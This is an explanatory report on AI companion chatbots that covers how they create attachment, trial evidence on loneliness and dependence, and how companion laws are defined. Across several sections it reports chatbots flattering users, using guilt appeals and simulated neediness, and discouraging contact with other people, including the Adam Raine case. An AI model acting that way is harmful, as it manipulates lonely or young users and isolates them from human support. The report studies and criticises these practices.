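# AI companions that exploit loneliness or imitate intimacy: design limits and disclosure duties

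## What AI companions are and how they create a sense of relationship

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs for, or a person uses for, a continuing social or emotional relationship. The person types or speaks, and the chatbot replies under a name and in a consistent manner. Over weeks, these exchanges come to seem to the person like a friendship, a romance or regular talks with a confidant. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of any text it receives.

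Some products are designed as companions from the start. Replika gives each user one companion to name and shape. Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, many of them written by users. Talkie, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Maoxiang, from ByteDance, are similar. A companion chatbot's operator is the business that makes it available to the public.

Some people also come to confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers offer for writing, coding and looking things up. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a friendship at work. Someone who isn't looking for a companion asks for help with a tense email, lets slip how angry a colleague made them, gets a warm reply, and says a little more next time. In a survey of chatbot users reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025),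 nearly half of those who did not name companionship as their main use still described the chatbot in companionship terms.

### From language model to companion

In an invented example, a user named Mara types, "My sister cancelled dinner again." A model that has had only its initial training might continue this as the opening of a short story, since a story is one likely place to find such a sentence. Developers therefore train it on example conversations until it answers as a helpful assistant would, "I'm sorry to hear that. Would you like help writing to her?" This reply is useful, but it doesn't sound like a friend's.

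A persona is the character a chatbot plays. The operator or the user writes a description of the character, and the software places it, hidden from view, before the conversation. A description might read "Theo, late twenties, dry, fond of Mara, writes short messages." The likeliest continuation of that text is something Theo would write, so Mara reads, "Again?? I was looking forward to hearing about it." The model had not spent Tuesday looking forward to anything; it produced the phrase because it fits the character. Many people shape their chatbot's character themselves. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that, among the US adults it classed as companion users, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

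Further training on human ratings changes the model itself. People compare pairs of replies, or users tap a thumbs-up, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of reply that scores better. Agreement tends to score well, so Theo's answer drifts towards "You're always the one making the effort. You deserve better", although nothing in the conversation shows who makes the effort. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people beyond what is true or good for them. Shi and colleagues argue that companies worsen it when they optimise for engagement, meaning time spent, messages sent and return visits. Making a model sound warmer may also make it less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage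 points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs.

Companions may also have persistent memory, which uses what a person said in earlier conversations to shape later ones. The model itself usually doesn't change between conversations. Instead, separate software saves notes (sister is Ana; cancelled in March; birthday on Friday), picks out the relevant ones and adds them to the model's input alongside the persona. The companion can then tell Mara, "That's the third time since March, and it's your birthday on Friday." A kind stranger could have written the reply without these details, but with them it feels as though only someone who knew her could have written it. Shi and colleagues hold that memory across sessions speeds up attachment for this reason.

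An AI companion with a voice can sigh before a word, and one with an avatar can look disappointed. The sigh and the expression add no new information, but they are cues that people ordinarily get only from one another.

Finally, the system can start a conversation. At noon on Wednesday, a timer triggers a message to Mara: "Still thinking about last night. Did Ana call?" The message reads as though someone had spent the morning thinking about her, though nothing had, and most people feel they owe a reply to a friend who has been worrying about them.

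### Why people respond as they do

People tend to attribute minds to things that behave as though they had one, which is called anthropomorphism. It takes very little to trigger. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum watched users confide in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions. Modern companions provide far more cues, since they can describe moods, troubles and wishes of their own. In the Elon University survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI "cares about my well-being". Even people who know better can feel cared for. One respondent who firmly denied the statement added that AI "is good at making me feel like it does".

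A second ingredient is feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened and understood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which this feeling accounted for more of the short-term comfort people drew from a companion than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Feeling heard encourages people to disclose more, as does knowing that a chatbot will not gossip at work or grow tired of the subject. Of the companion users surveyed by Elon University, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Between humans, one person admits something, the other admits something in return, and each admission makes a larger one easier. A chatbot persona can keep up its side of this exchange indefinitely by sharing invented troubles, while only the user takes any risk.

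Psychologists first applied attachment theory to infants and their carers, and later to adult bonds. They identify an attachment by four markers, and De Freitas finds signs of all four among companion users. Users keep the companion close, some leaving the app open while they work. They grieve when they lose it. After Replika removed erotic roleplay, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and many longed for the earlier version. They also use the companion as a "safe haven", turning to it for comfort in distress. Some treat it as a "secure base", a source of confidence for dealing with the rest of the world, though De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this marker is tentative.

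Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated the assistant below every human relationship. Some of that gap must come from who keeps using Replika, since people who never warmed to it had presumably deleted it before researchers could ask them. The result therefore describes committed users and cannot show how the app would affect a person picked at random.

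De Freitas adds that humans have a drive to give care as well as to seek it, and that a companion that appears hurt or needy engages that drive too. Most accounts leave this mechanism out. Unlike a celebrity, a companion can plead with a particular person, and leaving it then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to be suffering.

### What loneliness is, and how to measure it

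Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection, or poorer connection, than one wants. Researchers measure it separately from being alone, because a hermit may be content and a married teacher with forty colleagues may be desperately lonely.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, measured loneliness and social isolation with two scales that are commonly used together. The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) asks how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply, from never to always, and adds up the answers. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures isolation by asking how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help. Using both matters because a companion app could lower someone's loneliness score while the number of people they could phone in a crisis shrinks, and a study using only one scale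 would miss one of those changes.

The measures also differ in the period they cover. Asking people how lonely they feel right now, before and after a fifteen-minute chat, measures a passing state, while the items on the UCLA Loneliness Scale cover how they usually feel. A chat may therefore relieve momentary loneliness without necessarily changing the UCLA score.

### Who uses companions, and what for

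Published figures differ widely, and a good deal of the spread comes from what each survey counted.

In the autumn of 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital released an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people rated their AI companionship as middling. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical young user has a friend offline.

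Figures for younger children measure companion use less precisely. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, but this includes children who had only asked ChatGPT a factual question once. A survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, is more relevant. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of its 5,500 school-age respondents used AI both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The often-quoted figure of 72% comes from an older Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 US teenagers, from 2025. As Digital Journal reported,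 it counts anyone who had used an AI companion even once; 52% did so a few times a month.

Elon University's May 2026 survey, run by the polling firm YouGov, counted 27% of American adults online as AI companion users. That count is generous because using AI to amuse oneself was enough to qualify. Of those who qualified, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all American adults online. Most of this use happens on general-purpose assistants. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. However, the survey recruited people through their use of models like ChatGPT, so the sample leans toward those users.

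Counting messages gives much smaller numbers than counting people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, a figure that Bengio and colleagues repeat. With 700 million weekly users, even that small share is about a million people.

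Operators' own user totals also call for caution. De Freitas gives Replika 2.5 million users, while Liu and colleagues cite the company's count of over 30 million registered accounts. Most people who sign up for a companion evidently do not keep using it. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that the English-language apps together have 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users.

People most often say they use AI companions out of curiosity or for fun. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from a survey by Liu and colleagues of 404 adults who used a companion chatbot at least weekly. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons participants gave for starting, entertainment 26% and companionship 12%. Companionship made up 10% of their reasons for continuing.

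Loneliness is still important to understanding why people use AI companions. The most common app in that sample was Snapchat's My AI, which is part of a messaging service people already have and is easy to try on a whim. Participants may also have found it easier to tick "curiosity" than to admit to wanting company. Averages also hide the people of most concern. Liu and colleagues sorted participants into seven profiles, and three of these, covering 39% of the sample, scored high on loneliness. Members of one of those three, 11% of the sample, had both started and continued because they wanted a companion.

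### When a service becomes exploitation

Critics of AI companions worry mainly that operators exploit loneliness, that chatbots imitate an exclusive intimacy, and that people drift away from one another as a result. Yet each worry is closely related to something people want and may reasonably pay for. Pubs, dating agencies and romance novels all earn money from loneliness, and few people consider romance novelists predatory.

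A workable definition is that an operator exploits a need when it profits by acting on that need in a way that leaves the person worse off, or that the person would reject if they saw how it worked. The second condition follows Bengio and colleagues' account of autonomy, which requires that a person's motives be their own, not the product of manipulation, and that the person have a real opportunity to act on them.

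An app that keeps a widower company at three in the morning passes the test when it is applied to loneliness. A system fails if it detects that he is feeling low and uses that moment to sell him an upgrade, and so does a business that does well only while he stays lonely.

Imitated intimacy is harder to judge, because users often want the pretence. An adult who sets up a romance with a character, knowing it to be fiction, gets what was advertised. The problem arises when the chatbot presents love or need as fact and that claim bears on a real decision, such as whether to log off, pay or keep a secret. De Freitas draws a similar line. He would let designers keep constant availability, validation and empathic replies, but would have them remove simulated distress and guilt appeals, such as one companion app's "I exist solely for you, remember?"

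AI companions may isolate users through displacement or steering. Displacement means that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends, as television can, which may do harm without anyone exploiting anyone. Steering means that the chatbot runs other people down or discourages contact with them. In the Elon University survey, 6% of companion users said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to others. The most serious example comes from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Senate testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, the family described messages telling him that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show, whereas the chatbot had seen everything and was still his friend.

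Defenders of companions answer that adults can judge what is good for them and that most report good results. In Elon University's survey, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after using AI. These reports deserve weight, but they are weaker evidence where an operator has trained the model on users' approval, because users' satisfaction is then a product of that training and cannot serve as an independent check on it. Users' views of the relationship some months later, and the state of their other relationships by then, would be better evidence.

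An AI companion can exploit lonely people without anyone at the company intending it. If replies that make users feel guilty keep them talking, and the developer rewards whatever keeps them talking, training can produce a chatbot that uses guilt. An auditor who searches the company's emails for a plan to manipulate lonely people may find nothing, and would do better to examine how the chatbot behaves and what happens to the people who use it.

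## Weighing the evidence on loneliness, dependence and isolation

Whether companions help or harm depends heavily on what they are compared with. A man who chats with a companion tonight may feel better than if he had sat alone, worse than if he had rung his brother, and no different by the end of the month. Researchers have tested versions of all three comparisons, and some of the disagreement between their results comes from treating a finding about one as a finding about another.

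Randomised trials give the strongest evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else, so the groups start out alike on average and any later difference is probably due to the chatbot. Most of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If loneliness falls by 0.10 SD, a person who began in the middle of a group of 100 moves about four places towards the less lonely end.

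### Relief within a conversation

The best evidence that companions help covers the shortest period. In experiments by De Freitas and co-authors, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than talking to a task-based AI assistant, watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, sessions continued to relieve loneliness, but the benefit did not build up from one to the next.

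The claim that this comfort comes mainly from feeling heard rests on a mediation analysis, which tests whether the companion makes people feel heard and then whether those who feel more heard end up less lonely. Random assignment supports the first step, but the second is usually only a correlation, and someone whose mood is already improving may report feeling both more heard and less lonely.

A stranger is also a weak comparison, since the usual alternative to a companion is someone who might become a friend. Li, Folk and colleagues assigned people to text every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and the human peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas questions this trial because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and because it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may have given the human peers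 an advantage, but the chance of meeting is also part of what a human texting partner offers. A peer can also introduce someone to other people, which would matter much more over a term than in a single conversation.

### A three-week trial, and what its null result can rule out

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, completed a 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and an 18-item measure of social health four times. The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale, or in how they rated their assigned activity's effect on their relationships.

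Guingrich and Graziano did find a difference in the "desire to socially connect". On a five-point scale, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 against 1.46 for the word-game group, and 1.94 against 1.49 on day 14. By day 21 there was no significant gap. They read this as a greater wish to connect with other people, which would be a good sign. But the scale's three items are about whether the person wants or needs someone to talk to, support, or company "right now". A person whose needs are going unmet would also agree with those items, so the higher scores could just as easily be a warning sign.

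The trial found no effect on loneliness, but it could have missed one of about 0.3 SD in either direction. Suppose the two groups had finished with the same average score. The standard error of the difference between groups of 78 and 77 is about √(1/78 + 1/77), or 0.16 SD. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it would run from −0.31 to +0.31 SD. If scores on the 0-to-60 loneliness scale had an SD of 12 points (an invented figure, for illustration), 0.31 SD would be nearly four points, about the same as someone changing four of their twenty answers from "sometimes" to "often".

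The trial is evidence against large effects. If three weeks of using Replika had shifted loneliness by 0.6 SD, a trial of this size would have had about a 96% chance of detecting it. For a true effect of 0.10 SD, the chance falls to about 10%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's starting score would narrow the confidence interval to about ±0.22 SD if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, but that is still too wide to detect a small effect.

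Rare harms are even harder to detect. If Replika made one user in twenty lonelier by one SD and didn't affect anyone else, the group average would rise by only 0.05 SD, and about four of the 78 people would account for the whole increase. Even if none of the 78 had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be close to 4%.

The trial's findings on habit are more reassuring. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group had kept using the app, while 40 of 65 from the word-game group had kept playing. This is evidence that companions are not habit-forming for everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because these participants were assigned Replika.

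### Larger trials, in which everyone had a chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied enough people to look for small effects. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Adding or subtracting that direction made the model warmer or colder by measured amounts. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, from very cold to very warm, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions.

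On average, the warm models had no detectable effect on psychological health. Compared with the cold models, they changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make even modest average effects unlikely over a month. Memory made no difference to either outcome.

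Attachment did change, with people given warm models reporting 6 points more sadness out of 100 when conversations ended and an intention to seek AI companionship in future that was also about 6 points stronger. Meanwhile the warm models' appeal faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, which usually rise and fall together but don't always. In their data, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a warm model instead of a cold one would lead one more person in every 23 to show this pattern. When they compared warm models and personal topics with cold models and policy debates, it was one more person in every 11.

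The pattern is statistical, drawn from weekly ratings, and falls well short of a clinical diagnosis. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting (0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest), and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median commercial chatbot released in 2025 scored 0.28, already closer to the peak than to neutral.

People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than people who spent it discussing government policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The policy group had improved relative to these people and the feelings group had not, which suggests that the feelings group missed a benefit more than it was harmed. This last comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomise people between the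 two studies.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known trial, has a similar structure. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

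Across all conditions in Fang and colleagues' trial, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less over the month. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could reflect the time of year. Kirk and colleagues' main result has the same limitation. Both trials compare one way of using AI with another, so neither can show whether having an AI companion is better than having none.

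A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may matter more than its warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophantic chatbots with 3,075 participants. In the longest, a three-week study of a representative US sample, users became nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice. If friends come to seem like hard work by comparison, people could see less of them even if the chatbot never criticises anyone. However, lower satisfaction is only an early sign, and three weeks is too short to learn whether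 this happens.

### Taking the chatbot away

People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, so Zhao and colleagues studied users who stopped. In mid-2026 they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages that participants sent from other devices.

Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 SD. They also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly, and they spent no more or less time working. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

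This is the best causal evidence so far that AI use displaces human company, though the participants were mostly not looking for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they could not ask ChatGPT. Such small requests keep people in touch, and even a chatbot that only answers questions can remove the reason for making them.

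The effect is small and the estimate is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than out of the two-week group (14%), which can bias the comparison even after statistical correction. Participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. All of them had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out the people who would find stopping hardest. Zhao and colleagues' result can't be applied to companion apps, whose users might be giving up their warmest conversation of the day.

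### Why heavy users look worse off

Most alarming findings about companions come from comparing heavier users with lighter users. Fang and colleagues, for example, reported alongside their randomised results that participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not randomise how long people chatted beyond the minimum, so this is not a randomised finding, though newspapers and campaigners can easily quote it as one.

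Heavy chatbot users can be more likely to be lonely than other people even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Of these, 30% become heavy users because they have empty evenings to fill, while 10% of the others do. Then 60 of the 140 heavy users, or 43%, are lonely, which is more than twice the 16% rate among everyone else.

Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, which researchers call reverse causation if chatbot use was the supposed cause of the loneliness. A third factor can also increase both. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week of a study, for example, will probably talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier by the fourth. Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day won't remove this bias, because the marriage broke down later.

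Surveys that follow the same people over time provide somewhat better evidence. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and more for companionship. Those more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that the chatbot is linked to lower well-being mainly through lost human contact.

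That may be right, but the data also fit other explanations. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and well-being, so they cannot tell whether chatbots reduced time with friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict later well-being once they controlled for starting well-being and later use, and the indirect links they found were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD. They also lost 63% of the original sample, mostly because people had left the recruitment site, and users with lower well-being were more likely to return for the second survey.

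Repeated surveys let researchers test whether people who are lonelier than usual in one round turn to AI more by the next, and whether people who use AI more than usual are lonelier by the next. Folk and Dunn pose both questions in the title of a 2026 paper, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, which Zhang and colleagues list among the studies that link companions with greater loneliness, heavier reliance or less offline contact. Both effects can occur in the same person. If loneliness leads to use and use deepens loneliness, even slightly, the cycle can repeat many times in a year.

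Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for evidence of cause and effect without running a trial. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with users of other chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who had not posted about AI assistants, and compared how each group's language changed. The Replika users came to write more about other people and express more grief, which the researchers treat partly as a healthy sign. They also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

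Matching can balance only what shows up in earlier posts, so it can miss a bereavement that led someone to start using Replika and would have caused grief and loneliness with or without the app. The date of a person's first forum post also isn't the date they started using Replika, and people who join a forum about their companion are likely to be unusually attached to it. The sample period also includes early 2023, when Replika upset many users by removing erotic roleplay. The findings are a good reason to look for deterioration among committed users, but they can't establish how much of it the app caused.

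### How relief and decline can both be true

Suppose Mara, the user invented earlier, rates her loneliness out of 100 before and after each evening's chat with Theo. In the first week, her score falls from 50 to 40 during the chat and returns to 50 by the next evening. She finds Theo easier company than her sister Ana, so she rings Ana less and stops going to the Thursday quiz. After two months, her score starts each evening at 58 and falls to 48 during the chat.

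Each conversation with Theo has given her ten points of relief, so Theo works every time if she compares how she feels before and after a chat. But she needs Theo more than she used to, and she is lonelier than when she started. A researcher could correctly report a benefit after measuring her for fifteen minutes, or a decline after measuring her across two months.

No single trial has shown this whole sequence. Several of its parts have some support, including relief that doesn't build up over time, lower satisfaction with other people after weeks of flattery, and wanting that persists after liking fades. The opposite could also happen. Someone who feels calmer after a chat may sleep better and find it easier to ring a friend, so their loneliness before each chat would fall from week to week. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion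 became less lonely than students without the app and felt more connected to their university. Because the comparison group got no app, part of that gain may have come from having any new daily activity or from expecting to feel better.

A one-time survey of users also fits the idea that comfort and loneliness can coexist. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed responses from 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, most of them through general-purpose assistants. They sorted the users into five profiles, ranging from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more strongly that the relationship gave them care, closeness and belonging, but general loneliness hardly varied between the profiles. Loneliness concerns a person's whole life, so someone can feel cherished by a chatbot and still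 feel that nobody would notice if they fell ill. The survey can't show whether the intimate users would have been lonelier without the AI.

### The case for benefit, and Jacobs's reply

Defenders of AI companions can argue that a companion can't displace human contact a person doesn't have. For a housebound woman of 85 who has outlived her friends, the realistic alternative is an evening of silence or television, and companions have done best against alternatives like these. In De Freitas's experiments, they relieved loneliness more than YouTube did, and relief that lasts only an hour is worth having if it comes every evening and takes nothing away.

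People in acute distress are a second case. De Freitas cites a survey of Replika users in which 3% reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and respondents cannot know for certain what they would have done without the app. Still, if even a small fraction of them are right, that benefit would outweigh a slight average increase in loneliness. The survey result is also compatible with Yuan and colleagues' finding of more suicidal language among Replika users, because an app could attract people in crisis, help some of them and leave others worse off.

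Hardly anyone has tested either argument on the people it concerns. None of the long trials above set out to recruit isolated older adults or people in crisis, and participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial had an average age of 34. An operator that cites an 85-year-old widow to defend its product should be able to show how many of its users resemble her and how they are doing after six months.

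Jacobs, in a 2024 essay on "digital loneliness", replies that companions reproduce the loneliness they appear to treat. The argument concerns social recognition, or being seen and valued by others. A companion gives the signs of recognition, such as remembering a birthday or asking after a sore knee, but nobody is there to see or value the user. On this view, the user is still lonely but notices it less, and so loses the discomfort that would have driven them to look for company.

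Part of Jacobs's argument is a claim about what recognition is, which no trial could settle. Many users would say that they feel recognised and that this feeling is what they wanted. The other part is a prediction that people with AI companions will stop looking for human company, and the evidence on this is thin. The desire to connect rose briefly among Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users. This is evidence against the prediction if the rise reflected a wish for company, but weak evidence either way if it reflected an unmet need. Jacobs's argument also has less force for someone who has no company left to look for. Even then, a family may visit a grandmother less often because they know she has a chatbot, and a study that measures only her feelings would miss that reason.

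### Who seems most at risk

Heavy use that a person has freely chosen is the most consistent warning sign, whether it causes loneliness or results from it. An operator can ask why someone spends six hours a day on its product without first proving that the product made them lonely. In Fang and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also showed more dependence and problematic use. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier survey work that linked intensive use and frequent self-disclosure with lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked offline support.

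Hours of use are a crude measure on their own. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who used AI for longer each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer gained more, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it. What people talk about also seems to matter, since Kirk and colleagues found the largest rise in wanting without liking when people discussed personal topics with a warm model.

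Two plausible signs of risk, prior vulnerability and the belief that a chatbot has a mind, have weaker support than one might expect. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who scored as vulnerable on loneliness, mental health, self-esteem and similar measures with 47 who did not, and the vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives. With groups that small, only a large difference would have shown up. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more effect on their relationships, but they mostly described the effect as good. Sahandi and Banks found users who had formed intimate bonds without attributing a mind to the AI, so an auditor who looked only for mistaken beliefs would overlook them.

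De Freitas singles out two further groups on theoretical grounds. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may have nobody left to look after, and an AI companion that acts needy gives them something to care for. Adolescents become highly sensitive to social signals before they develop adult impulse control. The long trials enrolled adults, so the evidence on adolescents comes mainly from surveys, their own accounts and court cases over several deaths.

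## Working out which rules apply and who enforces them

State legislatures have acted before better evidence on adolescents is available. By July 2026, twelve American states had passed chatbot safety laws, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and China's national rule took effect that month. The laws define companions differently, so one product can fall squarely under New York's newest law, be a borderline case under China's, and face little more in France than a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine.

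Before comparing definitions, a company should check whether it is the operator and where its users are. California's and New York's laws bind whoever makes the chatbot available to people in the state. As Brinsa points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), a clothing brand that licenses another company's model for its own chat window can't assume the supplier is responsible for compliance. China's rule covers services offered to the public in China. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks the rule is unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

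### What counts as a companion

California's main companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), covers a chatbot that gives human-like replies, can sustain a relationship across several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The test is what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, so a general-purpose assistant that remembers personal details from earlier conversations could well qualify. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. That exclusion probably doesn't apply to assistants like ChatGPT, because people use them for much else. SB 1119 of 2026, known as Adam's Law, uses the same definition in its rules on children.

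New York's 2025 companion law is narrower, covering systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant has a good argument that the law does not apply.

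That argument fails under S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to any "covered AI companion". The term covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition does not mention relationships or social needs. The act exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, and a general-purpose assistant can discuss almost anything. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also reads the definition as broad, but found no ruling or regulation that applies it to a particular product.

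California excludes a game character that sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, but S9051B has no exemption for games. The act prohibits several features for minors, including output suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is human or alive. Read literally, this would stop a blacksmith in a fantasy game, whose lines a language model generates, from telling a 15-year-old player that he is a blacksmith. A court may well refuse to go that far, but the operator would have no exception in the text to rely on.

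China's Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, patterns of thought and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. Whether a product is covered depends partly on how people use it, which the provider does not fully control. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives the example of a writing assistant that becomes a confidant. The largest Chinese platforms resolved this uncertainty for their own products by removing custom personas and keeping their assistants.

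Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 use relationship tests closer to California's than to S9051B's. The EU's AI Act has no category for companions. Its Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5 prohibits practices that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because Article 5 doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, a regulator would have to argue that it forms part of a person's social situation and then prove significant harm. Proving harm would be difficult because the best trials find average effects close to zero.

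The table shows how each test applies to a romance app, an assistant with memory, a game character that talks only about its game, and a shop's customer-service bot. Several entries are predictions, because courts have not yet interpreted most of these definitions.

| Law | Romance app | General-purpose assistant with memory | Game character | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 and Adam's Law | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded if it also cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Excluded |
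| New York's 2025 law | Covered | Probably excluded if built and marketed mainly for efficiency or research | Covered only if it simulates a sustained relationship | Excluded |
| New York S9051B | Covered | Covered on a plain reading | Covered on a plain reading | Exempt only if it cannot answer on other topics |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Covered | Arguable | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
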